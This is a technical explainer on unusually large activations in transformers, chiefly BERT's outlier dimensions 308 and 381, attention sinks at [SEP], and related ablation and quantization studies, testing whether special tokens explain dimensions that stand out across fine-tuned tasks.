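# Large, stable activations at special tokens in transformers, and whether they explain why the same dimensions stand out across tasks

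## The hypothesis and the terms needed to test it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models and many image models. It splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, or square patches of a picture) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, which it updates layer by layer. Most of these numbers are small, but *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that a few are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, occur at a single token position, and stay nearly the same from one input to the next.

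The large values often occur at tokens added automatically to the text, such as a marker that opens every input, and they recur at the same few places in the list. When researchers fine-tune copies of one pre-trained model, training each further on a different task, the same places in the list also tend to stand out in every copy. A natural hypothesis is that the large values explain this pattern. They would occur at prominent tokens, namely the one BERT-style models use for classification, the separators between sentences, and the words most important to a sentence's meaning. Because every task's inputs contain such tokens, the same places would stand out each time.

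This hypothesis combines three claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the others. We need a few terms to tell them apart.

### The table and the blocks that write to it

The lists form a table with one row per token and one column per place in the list. This table is the hidden state, and a transformer produces a new one after every layer. Its size is T × d, for T tokens and d columns, in the notation of *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Each numbered column is a dimension, and the number at one token and one dimension is an activation. BERT-base, the smaller of the two main versions of the language model introduced in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), has 12 layers and 768 dimensions, so a ten-token input produces twelve tables of 7,680 activations each. The rows change with the text, but the columns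 keep their numbers, so "dimension 308" refers to the same column for every input.

A layer does not replace the table. Each of its blocks computes an update F and adds it to what is already there:

new H = H + F(H)

This is the residual connection, and it lets large values persist across blocks. If an early block writes 2,000 into a cell, the value stays near 2,000 until a later block adds roughly −2,000. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that the blocks in between typically add values two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the large ones.

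Tokens exchange information only in the attention blocks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes blocks made of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head scores every token that the current token may attend to, then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The head's output is the weighted sum of the tokens' "value" vectors. Softmax weights are always positive and sum to one, so a head cannot give every token zero weight. If four tokens are equally irrelevant, for example, each still gets a weight of 0.25.

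*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a widely discussed account in which spare attention weight collects on tokens that carry little information, such as separators, start tokens and background patches in images. An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention whatever its meaning. It can be nearly harmless. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one head of the language model Gemma 7B, the start token had the smallest value vector, so heavy attention to it added almost nothing to the head's output. Sinks are identified from attention weights and large activations from the hidden state, so measuring one does not establish the other, even though they often occur at the same token.

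### Normalisation

Transformers also rescale each token's row to a standard size at regular points. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the method that BERT uses, LayerNorm. For a row x with d numbers in it:

yᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that row's own numbers, while gᵢ (the gain) and bᵢ (the bias) are parameters that the model learns for dimension i. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction of the mean, giving RMSNorm, which most large language models now use:

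yᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … ) / d)

Both formulas compute their statistics from one row at a time, so a huge activation shrinks the other entries in its own row but doesn't affect how other tokens are normalized. For example, a row of 768 numbers in which one is 1,000 and the rest are 1 has an RMS of about 36. Before the gain, RMSNorm turns the 1,000 into 27.7 and each of the others into 0.028. The large value is limited because no entry can exceed √d at this stage, but the rest of the row is reduced to nearly zero.

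By contrast, the same gain gᵢ multiplies dimension i at every token, so a gain ten times the usual size makes every value in that column ten times as large as the usual gain would.

The position of the normalisation also matters. In the original transformer and in BERT, each block's result is LayerNorm(x + F(x)), so the hidden state is the direct output of the normalisation and reflects its gains and biases. Most current language models instead compute x + F(RMSNorm(x)). They normalise only the copy that feeds the block, so the normalisation does not limit the size of the hidden state itself. An activation in the thousands is therefore arithmetically unremarkable in LLaMA 2, Meta's family of language models, but not in BERT, and raw activation sizes from the two kinds of model are not directly comparable.

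### Special tokens

A special token is one added by the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. BERT has two that matter here. The classification token, [CLS], comes first in every input, and the classifier uses its final row when the task is to label a whole text. [SEP] marks the boundary between two sentences, such as a question and the passage that may answer it. Many vision transformers also have a classification token alongside the image patches.

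Language models that generate text usually have a start token at the beginning of the sequence. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the Llama 2 tokenizer includes it "if requested". The first token of a Llama 2 input may therefore be a special token or an ordinary word, depending on how the researcher called the tokenizer, and it is important to report which. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) points out that models without a start token also develop an attention sink at the first position.

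In these generative models, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. As *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the hidden states of a fixed first token therefore do not depend on the text that follows. All of a start token's activations, large and small, are exactly the same in every input. The architecture alone explains this stability, whether or not the activations are important. In BERT, by contrast, every token attends in both directions, so the row for [CLS] can change with the sentence.

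### One large cell or one large column

Now for the confusion that causes most of the trouble. Suppose a four-token input, a start token followed by three words, has these activations in two of its dimensions:

| | Dimension A | Dimension B |
|---|---|---|
| start token | 50 | 5 |
| "rivers" | 0.2 | 5 |
| "carry" | 0.2 | 5 |
| "silt" | 0.2 | 5 |
| average over all four | 12.65 | 5 |
| average without the start token | 0.2 | 5 |

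Averaged over all tokens, dimensions A and B both look large, and A looks larger. But A is large only at the start token, while B is large at every token. Without the start token, A's average falls to 0.2 and B's stays at 5. The medians over all tokens, also 0.2 and 5, would reveal the difference too. The standard deviation over the four tokens would mislead in a different way, since it is about 21.6 for A and zero for B.

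A large cell raises its column's average less in a longer text, but the effect can still be substantial. Sun, Chen and colleagues found activations of about 2,000 in LLaMA 2 7B, where the median is about 0.2. If one cell in a column of 4,096 tokens is 2,000 and the rest are 0.2, the average is 0.69, more than three times the typical value.

The same paper distinguishes massive activations from outlier features, a term from older work on compressing models. A massive activation is a single cell, the value of one dimension at one token, with a magnitude above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state. An outlier feature is a whole column, meaning one dimension across all tokens. No dimension counted as both in the two LLaMA 2 models checked. The image model MAE ViT-L has a clear example of a large column without massive activations, since its dimension 927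 is large at every token. "Outlier dimension" is a looser term. Some researchers use it for a dimension with unusually large values and others for one with unusually variable values, measured over many tokens or over many inputs. Whether one large cell is enough to make a dimension an outlier depends on the definition used.

Even experienced researchers can mistakenly include special tokens in an analysis. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) carries an erratum because an earlier version included the start token of one protein model and the end token of another, whose representations were much larger than the rest. Removing them raised the estimate of how many dimensions the data effectively fill, but the reported pattern of expansion and contraction remained.

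The error can also run in the opposite direction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, worried that dimension 788 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32% of the variance, was contaminating every measurement on that model. But the 32% figure applied to the tokens of the user's request. The dimension did not dominate at the control token just before the answer, where the measurements that mattered took place. A test of the hypothesis therefore has to report its numbers token by token, or at least with and without the special tokens.

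### Three claims and their rivals

The hypothesis comes apart as follows.

1. Special tokens carry large activations that stay nearly the same from input to input.
2. Semantically central words carry large activations.
3. One or both of these facts explain why the same dimensions stand out across tasks.

If special tokens carry the large values, the largest values in a hidden state should occur at [CLS], [SEP] or the start token, in the same dimensions and at about the same size for very different texts. Deleting the special token should make the large value disappear or move. If it moves to whichever word is now first, the token's special status did not cause it.

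The claim about central words can be tested within a single sentence. In "the surgeon operated on the boy", "surgeon" and "operated" should have larger activations than "the" and "on", and rewriting the sentence around a different word should shift the large values to that word. There is some reason to expect the reverse. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model loses little information by storing a constant in the row of a token with little meaning, but would lose more by reusing a meaningful word's row that way. They offer this as a possible reason, not an experimental result. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the activations' stability, because a number that is the same in every text cannot distinguish one text from another. A word's row may also contain a lot of information without any one activation being large. A probe, which is a small model trained on hidden states to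 see whether they contain some piece of information, does not measure the size of activations.

Explaining the stable dimensions is the most demanding part of the hypothesis. If prominent tokens are the reason these dimensions stand out, the dimensions should look ordinary when those tokens' rows are left out, as dimension A did. Ablation, which sets chosen numbers to zero or to their average, should harm the model mainly by changing the dimension's values at those few tokens. The dimension in which the special token is large must also be the one that stands out after fine-tuning.

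Whether a dimension counts as an outlier depends on the measure. Suppose a researcher records only the [CLS] row for each of 1,000 inputs, and one dimension is 50 every time. Its average is 50 and its variance is zero, so it is not an outlier under a criterion based on variance. A more constant value at a special token therefore supports the first claim more strongly, but it explains less about dimensions that researchers selected because they vary.

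Other explanations do without prominent tokens altogether:

- Learned normalisation parameters: Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, connect BERT-base's dimensions 308 and 381, which are large at nearly every token, with unusually large gains and biases in LayerNorm.
- Token frequency: *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links the outliers to how often tokens occur in the pre-training data, and *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that outlier dimensions in the last layer favour the prediction of frequent tokens.
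- Position: in the seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, whatever the token meant.
- Inheritance: fine-tuning for every task starts from the same pre-trained weights, so the copies may share dimensions simply because the original had them.

These explanations are not mutually exclusive, and *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) lists both frequency and normalisation parameters. But they predict different things. A large gain should scale up a column at all tokens. A frequency effect should appear at common words as well as special tokens, and a position effect should appear at whichever token comes first. Inheritance predicts that fine-tuned copies of one model will agree on the same numbered dimensions, but gives no reason for separately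 pre-trained models to do so.

These explanations are hard to separate using ordinary text. [CLS] fits three of them because it is a special token, always comes first, and appears in every training example. Separating them requires an intervention, such as putting a rare word first, moving a common one, or deleting [CLS] and checking where the large activation then appears.

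## Two dimensions of BERT-base that are large at nearly every token

BERT-base has an early example of dimensions that stand out whatever the input, but it fits the hypothesis badly because these dimensions, 308 and 381, are large at nearly every token, not only at [CLS] or [SEP]. Kovaleva and colleagues described them in 2021 in work on pruning, which sets some of a network's parameters to zero. Earlier studies had found that BERT tolerates a lot of pruning, but Kovaleva and colleagues found that zeroing just 48 of the model's more than 100 million parameters, all belonging to these two dimensions, badly damaged its predictions.

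### Selecting the dimensions

Kovaleva and colleagues identified outlier dimensions from the model's parameters, not its activations. For the LayerNorm that ends each layer, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the 768 gains and of the 768 biases. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its gain and its bias were both at least three standard deviations from their respective means in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, dimensions 308 and 381 met this criterion.

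In layer 11, for example, the gains average 0.817 with a standard deviation of 0.062, and the biases average −0.040 with a standard deviation of 0.068. Dimension 308 has a gain of 1.671, almost 14 standard deviations above the mean, and a bias of −0.667, about nine below. Dimension 381 has a gain of 0.185, about ten standard deviations below the mean, and a bias of 1.234, almost 19 above. According to the published values, dimension 308 meets both conditions in eight of the 12 layers, and dimension 381 meets them in seven.

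As the example shows, an extreme parameter can be a small one. The gain of dimension 381 is below average in every layer and the smallest of all 768 in layers 4 to 9. The gain of dimension 308 is below average in layers 1 to 7, well above average in layers 8 to 11, and the smallest of all in layer 12.

This complicates the usual explanation, given for instance in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), that BERT's fixed outlier dimensions come mainly from LayerNorm's gains and biases. In layer 9, dimension 381 has a gain of 0.262 and a bias of 0.695. An incoming value one standard deviation above the row's mean therefore becomes about 0.96, close to the 0.80 that average parameters would give. Yet Kovaleva and colleagues' heat map shows visibly high values for 381 in layers 7 to 10. The value must already be far from the row's mean when it reaches the LayerNorm, and the low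 gain then shrinks it.

The large values may come from the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Its output weights for dimensions 308 and 381 are also unusually large. However, zeroing the outlier weights of the linear layers made no significant difference in preliminary experiments, so their source remains unclear. The paper does not explain why the outliers emerge, but *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) later linked them to token frequency.

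### Removing the dimensions from a language model

Kovaleva and colleagues disable a dimension by setting its gain and bias to zero in the final LayerNorm of each of the 12 layers. Each of these LayerNorms then outputs zero in that dimension for every token in any input. This zeroes 24 parameters for one dimension and 48 for two.

They first tested the effect on BERT's original training task, guessing hidden words. They hid 15% of the tokens in passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured cross-entropy loss, which rises as the model gives the correct word less probability.

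| Dimensions disabled in BERT-base | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 2.30 |
| one ordinary dimension (average) | 2.31 |
| two random ordinary dimensions (average of 1,000 draws) | 2.31 |
| 381 | 2.44 |
| 308 | 3.32 |
| 308 and 381 | 4.53 |

If these losses use natural logarithms, as is standard, the typical probability of the correct word (its geometric mean) falls from about 10% to about 1%. Disabling both dimensions adds 2.23 to the loss, which is more than the sum of disabling 308 alone (1.02) and 381 alone (0.14), so each dimension seems to partly compensate when only the other is disabled.

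Another control tested whether the size of the parameters alone explained the damage. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the 24 largest gains in the model, along with their paired biases, and the loss rose only to 2.74. Disabling the 24 largest biases and their paired gains raised it to 3.42. They concluded that it matters that the extreme parameters recur at the same position in layer after layer. However, dimension 308 or 381 has the largest bias in eight of the 12 layers, so the control using the largest biases probably disabled some of the parameters at those two dimensions, which makes it a weaker comparison.

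All six BERT-family models that Kovaleva and colleagues tested had such dimensions, although the team had to loosen its rule for two of them. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that was trained differently, disabling two outlier dimensions raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. One test passage praised the film *Ghostbusters* for its blend of comedy, action and horror, with the word "action" hidden. The intact model filled in the right word, as did a version with two random dimensions disabled, but the version without the outlier dimensions filled in "dinner". *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026), which analyzes RoBERTa's attention weights, also identifies one of the dimensions on Kovaleva and colleagues' list. Dimension 588 stands out in all 12 layers of that analysis, even though the method does not use LayerNorm parameters.

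### Before and after fine-tuning

The more informative experiments used GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT-base on each task. In one experiment, they disabled the dimensions after fine-tuning and tested the copy without further training. In the other, they disabled the dimensions before fine-tuning so that the rest of the network could adjust. The table shows the full model's score on each task (accuracy or correlation) and the change in points under each condition.

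| Task | Full model | 308 off after | 381 off after | Both off after | Random pair off after | Both off before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 88.8 | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| CoLA | 56.8 | −2.2 | −22.2 | −32.3 | −0.5 | −2.9 |
| MNLI | 84.1 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| SST-2 | 92.5 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 | +0.1 | −1.7 |
| QQP | 89.8 | −1.0 | −10.8 | −13.0 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
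| QNLI | 90.6 | −1.9 | −7.3 | −12.2 | 0.0 | −2.3 |
| RTE | 61.7 | −7.2 | −5.0 | −10.0 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| MRPC | 87.2 | −10.5 | −4.6 | −8.6 | −1.1 | −1.1 |

Removing both dimensions after fine-tuning lowers scores by 8.6 to 44.1 points, while removing a random pair lowers them by about one point at most. Removing the same two dimensions before fine-tuning lowers scores by only 0.7 to 2.9 points. The average drop in this case is about 1.5 points in the published table but 1.1 in the paper's text.

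A fine-tuned model depends on dimensions 308 and 381, but a model can learn the task without them. The large losses therefore do not show that these dimensions contain information about grammar or sentence similarity that BERT has nowhere else. A simpler possibility is that the later layers have come to rely on large values in these dimensions. Replacing the values with zero would then disrupt every calculation that uses them, even if they were nearly constant and carried little information about the text. Replacing them with their average would have tested this better, because it would remove the variation but keep the values large.

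The recovery is not strong evidence that the dimensions are unimportant either. Fine-tuning can change the rest of the network, and Kovaleva and colleagues expected most of the performance to return because even a randomly initialized BERT can learn GLUE tasks fairly well. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) similarly states in its title that fine-tuning BERT with selected dimensions "revealed its redundant nature".

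Which of the two dimensions matters more also depends on the task. On STS-B, which tests how well a model rates the similarity in meaning of two sentences, removing 308 lowers the score by 23.4 points, while removing 381 lowers it by only 4.4. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, the losses are 2.2 and 22.2. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell if a review is positive, removing either dimension alone lowers the score by at most 3.4 points, but removing both lowers it by 20.8. The same dimensions can therefore matter in every fine-tuned copy without serving the same function in each. This fits poorly with an explanation in which a prominent token supplies one fixed signal that every task uses.

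Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, disabling 308 before fine-tuning lowered the score by 5.1 points, disabling 381 raised it by 4.0, and disabling both lowered it by 0.7. This pattern has no obvious explanation. Differences of 20 points or more are much safer to interpret, particularly because disabling the random pairs had so little effect.

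This experiment measured damage in the fine-tuned copies, not the size of their activations, so it doesn't establish that a search for large or variable dimensions in each copy would pick out 308 and 381 again. Other studies have examined this in fine-tuned models. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) offers a small piece of evidence on size. In a BERT-base fine-tuned on QNLI, a question-answering task, a few dimensions still dominated the activations, though the activation statistics came from only 64 examples. Rounding the weights and activations to 8 bits cut accuracy from 89.66% to 54.33%, close to guessing on a task with two possible answers. An 8-bit number has only 256 levels, so a few very large values force wide gaps between the levels, and many different small values round to the same level.

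### Nearly every token

In a brief WikiText experiment in the 2021 paper, up to 95% of the input tokens had abnormally high magnitudes at the outlier dimensions. This is the paper's most important detail for the hypothesis. One [CLS] and one [SEP] make up less than 1% of a 256-token passage, the maximum length in the loss tests, so even huge values at both could not account for the other 94%.

The pattern is therefore a large column, like dimension B in the earlier example, rather than one large cell at [CLS], and it would remain if a researcher deleted the rows for the special tokens. It is also a problem for the claim about semantically central words. Any 95% of the tokens in ordinary English must include "the", "of" and punctuation, so large values in these dimensions cannot distinguish the words that matter most to a sentence.

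The 95% figure measures how many tokens have abnormal values, not how large those values are, so [CLS] or [SEP] could still have larger values than ordinary words. Su and colleagues list [SEP] and [CLS] as BERT's typical attention sinks, but that does not show how large the activations at these tokens are.

Kovaleva and colleagues found that zeroing the two dimensions in the last layer alone did not disrupt the model. The loss was 2.30 for the full model, 2.67 with the dimensions zeroed in the last two layers, and 4.53 with them zeroed in all 12, and it rose progressively as they included earlier layers. If the dimensions mattered because they gave the classifier a large value in the last layer's [CLS] row, zeroing them in that layer alone should have caused much of the increase in loss.

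This test measured the loss on masked words, not classifier accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about [CLS]. The last layer may already shrink these dimensions before anything else uses them, which could explain the result. In layer 12, the gain for dimension 308 falls to 0.273, the smallest of all 768, and the bias for dimension 381 is close to the average. Either way, most of the harm seems to come from removing the values before later layers process them.

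These ablations cannot show which tokens matter, because zeroing a gain and a bias clears the column at every token. A direct test would clear dimensions 308 and 381 only in the rows for [CLS] and [SEP], then only in the rows for words, and compare the losses. If nearly all of the damage came from clearing the rows for the two special tokens, part of the hypothesis could still be true, since a column may be large at every token but important at only a few.

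### Why these two numbers

BERT's design doesn't make columns 308 and 381 special. Kovaleva and colleagues found that the BERT-base checkpoints distributed by Google and by Hugging Face have outliers at different positions, with positive values in one checkpoint and negative values in the other. Both checkpoints use the same configuration, so if [CLS] or the architecture determined which dimensions have outliers, the positions should have matched.

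Kovaleva and colleagues had no public checkpoints from BERT's original pre-training, so they trained a smaller version from scratch. This model, BERT-medium, had eight layers and 512 dimensions, and they saved it every 2,000 steps. All gains started at the same value, as did all biases, but after roughly 50,000 steps some of them began to move away from the rest. The training loss started to fall at about the same time, but the researchers left open whether one change caused the other.

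By the end of the new training run, only dimension 417 met the three-standard-deviation criterion for both parameters. Here too, the outlier was in a different dimension from those in the official model, BERT-medium, which has two.

This fits the inheritance explanation well. Fine-tuning is short compared with pre-training, so copies of one checkpoint can keep the extreme parameters they started with, however similar or different their tasks are. Inheritance does not explain why pre-training produces such columns.

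### Newer encoders

BERT dates from 2018, and its successors differ from it in the components involved here. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best known of them, ModernBERT, as a faster replacement that can process longer texts. ModernBERT keeps [CLS] and [SEP], and its base version also has 768 dimensions. But it normalises before each block rather than after, and its LayerNorms have no biases.

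The 2021 rule cannot be applied to ModernBERT as written, because the rule requires both an extreme gain and an extreme bias, and ModernBERT's LayerNorms have no biases. The mechanism that makes a column large at every token would also have to differ, because the LayerNorms inside ModernBERT's layers rescale only the copy that each block receives. The linear layers inside the blocks also have no biases, so no single parameter in the blocks adds the same constant to a column at every token. A column could still become large at every token, but only if the blocks computed a similar update for very different tokens or if the column were already large in the input embeddings.

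It is unknown whether ModernBERT has an equivalent of dimensions 308 and 381. No published study appears to have mapped its outlier dimensions or disabled them one by one. The most direct statement is in stellars' model card *jhu-clsp/mmBERT-base*, for a compressed version of a multilingual ModernBERT. The card gives "large per-channel activation outliers" as the reason for choosing a particular compression method, but does not list their sizes, dimension numbers or tokens.

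*MoganBERT-TR* (2026) has better data on a related question. It compares two methods of training Turkish encoders with the ModernBERT-base architecture over 10,000 steps. One model only predicted hidden words, as BERT does, while the other predicted the next word for the first quarter of its training. A single direction accounted for 28.1% of the variance of the text representations in the first model and 11.9% in the second. The architecture, tokenizer and data were the same, so the special tokens alone cannot explain the difference.

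However, a direction is a weighted combination of dimensions and need not line up with any one dimension. Variance also differs from size. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports the share of sentence-embedding variance that lies in the most variable dimension of each of 19 models. The share was 41% for GPT-2, 1.5% for BERT-base, and below 1% for multilingual BERT, low enough for Parupudi to class that model as well spread. Yet Kovaleva and colleagues had found three outlier dimensions in multilingual BERT, and disabling them raised its loss from 1.93 to 6.92. A model can therefore depend heavily on dimensions that don't dominate its variance, so a low variance share in a newer encoder would not rule out such dimensions.

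Parupudi's removal test also resembles the result for BERT's last layer. In the nine models with the most concentrated variance, removing the ten leading directions from the output embeddings raised their average correlation with human similarity judgements and other labels from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions changed little. Dominant values can apparently make a model's output less useful even where similar values are necessary inside the model. However, this test again removed directions, not numbered dimensions.

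The evidence on other encoders is just as indirect. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) examined 25 language models using only the activations at chosen words, which leaves out the special tokens. In the middle layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, a few directions account for nearly all of the variance, and some dimensions have unusually large values. BERT and DeBERTa-v3-large, a newer encoder, change gradually from layer to layer and show no such concentration of variance. That makes an extreme version of the pattern unlikely in DeBERTa at ordinary words, but does not rule out a moderately large, nearly constant dimension like those in BERT.

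ModernBERT may show a different pattern. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues found that normalising before each block is the key design choice that lets massive activations and attention sinks occur together. ModernBERT also normalises before each block, so its largest values might appear at only a few tokens, as in generative models, rather than in the same dimensions at nearly every token. If those few tokens are [CLS] and [SEP], the first part of the hypothesis would fit ModernBERT better than it fits BERT. But this prediction is based on models that generate text, and nobody seems to have tested it in a bidirectional encoder.

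Comparing other recent models would help separate the possible causes. According to *NeoBERT* (2025), NomicBERT normalises after each block, as BERT does, but uses the same rotary position encoding as ModernBERT. NeoBERT uses RMSNorm before each block, and *EuroBERT* (2025) also uses RMSNorm. If BERT's pattern depends on where normalisation happens, NomicBERT should have large columns and ModernBERT and NeoBERT should not. Warner and colleagues also released all of ModernBERT's intermediate training checkpoints, so researchers could track any large columns from when they first appear without training their own model.

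## Separator tokens and word frequency in BERT

Dimensions 308 and 381 of BERT-base are large at nearly every token, but this does not rule out a particular role for [SEP], the separator token. An attention head sometimes has nothing useful to add to a token's row, and large values at [SEP] may allow it to add nothing in those cases.

### Heads that do nothing

To leave a token's representation nearly unchanged, an attention head must output almost zero. It cannot give every token zero weight, but it can put nearly all of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. [SEP] is a convenient choice because every BERT input contains it.

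*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base and found heavy attention to [SEP]. Most passages had 128 tokens, two of them [SEP], so [SEP] would have received about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] received more than half. Heads in earlier layers often favoured [CLS], and heads in the deepest layers favoured full stops and commas.

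Clark and colleagues found that over 90% of [SEP]'s attention went to itself and the other [SEP]. If [SEP] gathered a summary of the passage for other tokens to read, it should attend broadly to the passage. They suggested that attention to [SEP] is instead a "no-op", a computing term for an instruction that does nothing. This fits well with one head in layer 8, which links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy. For words that are not nouns, where that link does not apply, the head mostly attends to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues also calculated how much BERT's training loss would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, changing it made very little difference to the loss.

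The idea also requires the vectors at [SEP] to be small, which Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, checked directly. They wrote a head's output for one token as

output = Σⱼ αⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here αⱼ is the attention weight on token j, and f(xⱼ) is what the head would add to the row if all of its attention went to that token. A token contributes a lot only if αⱼ and f(xⱼ) are both large. At [SEP], f(xⱼ) tends to be shorter when αⱼ is larger (rank correlation −0.69), so heavy attention to [SEP] tends to add little to the row. The correlation was −0.34 at [CLS], −0.25 at full stops and commas, and −0.06 at all other tokens.

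### Why doing nothing might need large values

Work on quantization, which stores a network's numbers in fewer bits, connected these findings to large activations. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021), in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, found that rounding all of BERT's activations to 8 bits cut accuracy on MNLI from 84.9% to 42.7%. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. When they left only the sums after the feed-forward blocks unrounded, accuracy recovered to 82.6%.

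The trouble came from a few values in those sums that were more than six standard deviations from the mean of the whole table. These outliers tended to occur at [SEP], in the same few dimensions across many inputs. The pattern appeared in every layer and for every GLUE task that Bondarenko and colleagues tested. In one layer 11 head, they found that a few components of the query and key vectors determined its attention to [SEP], and they suspected that the outliers produced those components.

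Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, developed this into a four-step argument:

1. A head leaves a row nearly unchanged by putting most of its attention on common, uninformative tokens with small value vectors.
2. This requires a large gap between their attention scores and the scores of the other tokens. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero unless the gap is infinite.
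3. Normalisation limits how large any value can be when it reaches the attention block. To produce a large gap anyway, the previous feed-forward block must output a very large value.
4. Because the unwanted weights never reach zero, training keeps pushing the gap wider, so the large values keep growing.

A calculation shows why the second and third steps matter. If 127 tokens in a 128-token passage have equal scores, the remaining token needs a score about 9.4 higher to receive 99% of the attention, and about 11.7 higher to receive 99.9%.

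LayerNorm makes the gap harder to widen because it caps every entry in a row of 768 numbers at about 27.7 before the gain is applied. If the rest of the row has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, an outlier of 10 becomes 9.4 and one of 100 becomes 26.7. Raising the raw value far above 100 hardly changes what the attention block receives.

If the fourth step is right, outliers should grow with longer training. Puccetti and colleagues fine-tuned saved checkpoints of another BERT-base model on MNLI, then removed the model's two outlier dimensions, 218 and 674. The removal caused damage after about 80,000 training steps, and the damage grew until about one million steps, then fluctuated. This supports the prediction only indirectly, because the damage is not a direct measure of the outliers' size.

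#### Where the outliers were

To locate the outliers, Bondarenko and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and recorded the feed-forward outputs in layers 10 and 11, using the same threshold of six standard deviations. More than 97% of the outliers were at [SEP], full stops or commas. Because this is a share of the most extreme values, it is compatible with Kovaleva and colleagues' finding of abnormal values at up to 95% of tokens. A dimension could be moderately large at every word and far larger at [SEP].

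The two studies might not have identified the same dimensions. In both layers, Bondarenko and colleagues found the most outliers in dimension 180, not 308 or 381. They measured the output of the feed-forward block before the residual connection and LayerNorm, while Kovaleva and colleagues selected dimensions by their LayerNorm parameters. The hypothesis requires that the dimension that is large at [SEP] also be the one that stands out across tasks, and the 97% figure does not establish this. Outliers also occur at full stops and commas, which are part of the writer's text, so they are not limited to special tokens.

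Bondarenko and colleagues illustrated the do-nothing pattern with the third attention head because dimension 180 falls in the third block of 64 dimensions. This is a weak reason to choose that head. Every head in a standard transformer computes its queries and keys from all 768 dimensions, so the position of dimension 180 does not link it to the third head in particular. The head does show the pattern, with most of its attention on [SEP], full stops and commas.

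#### Letting the weights reach zero

The argument makes a testable prediction. If heads could do nothing without a huge gap in scores, training should not produce such large values. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two ways to make this possible. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights and cuts off the ends:

clipped weight = clip((ζ − γ) · softmax(x) + γ, 0, 1)

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, every attention weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero, so training stops pushing it lower. The second method, gated attention, multiplies each head's output by a learned number between zero and one, so the gate can turn the head off whatever its attention weights are.

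They pre-trained BERT-base from scratch with each method, twice per version. The table shows the largest value in the attention layers' output, averaged over the validation data. It also shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

| BERT-base version | Largest value | Perplexity | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| Clipped softmax | 21.5 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
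| Gated attention | 39.2 | 4.45 | 4.65 |

Clipping reduced the largest value by about 97% and gating by 95%, and prediction improved slightly. Further tests of clipping also fit the argument. Clipping had little effect when it let weights reach exactly one but not exactly zero (the largest value was 741) or when the cutoff was about ten times lower (688).

This is strong evidence that attention to uninformative tokens helps cause BERT's largest values. All three versions had the same special tokens in their inputs, so [SEP] alone is not enough to produce values in the hundreds. However, clipped softmax worked less well in OPT-125M, a small model that generates text. It lowered the largest value from 340 to 63, but made the distribution of values more extreme overall and increased the error at 8 bits, which Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain. Gating worked in OPT-125M, reducing the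 largest value to 8.7.

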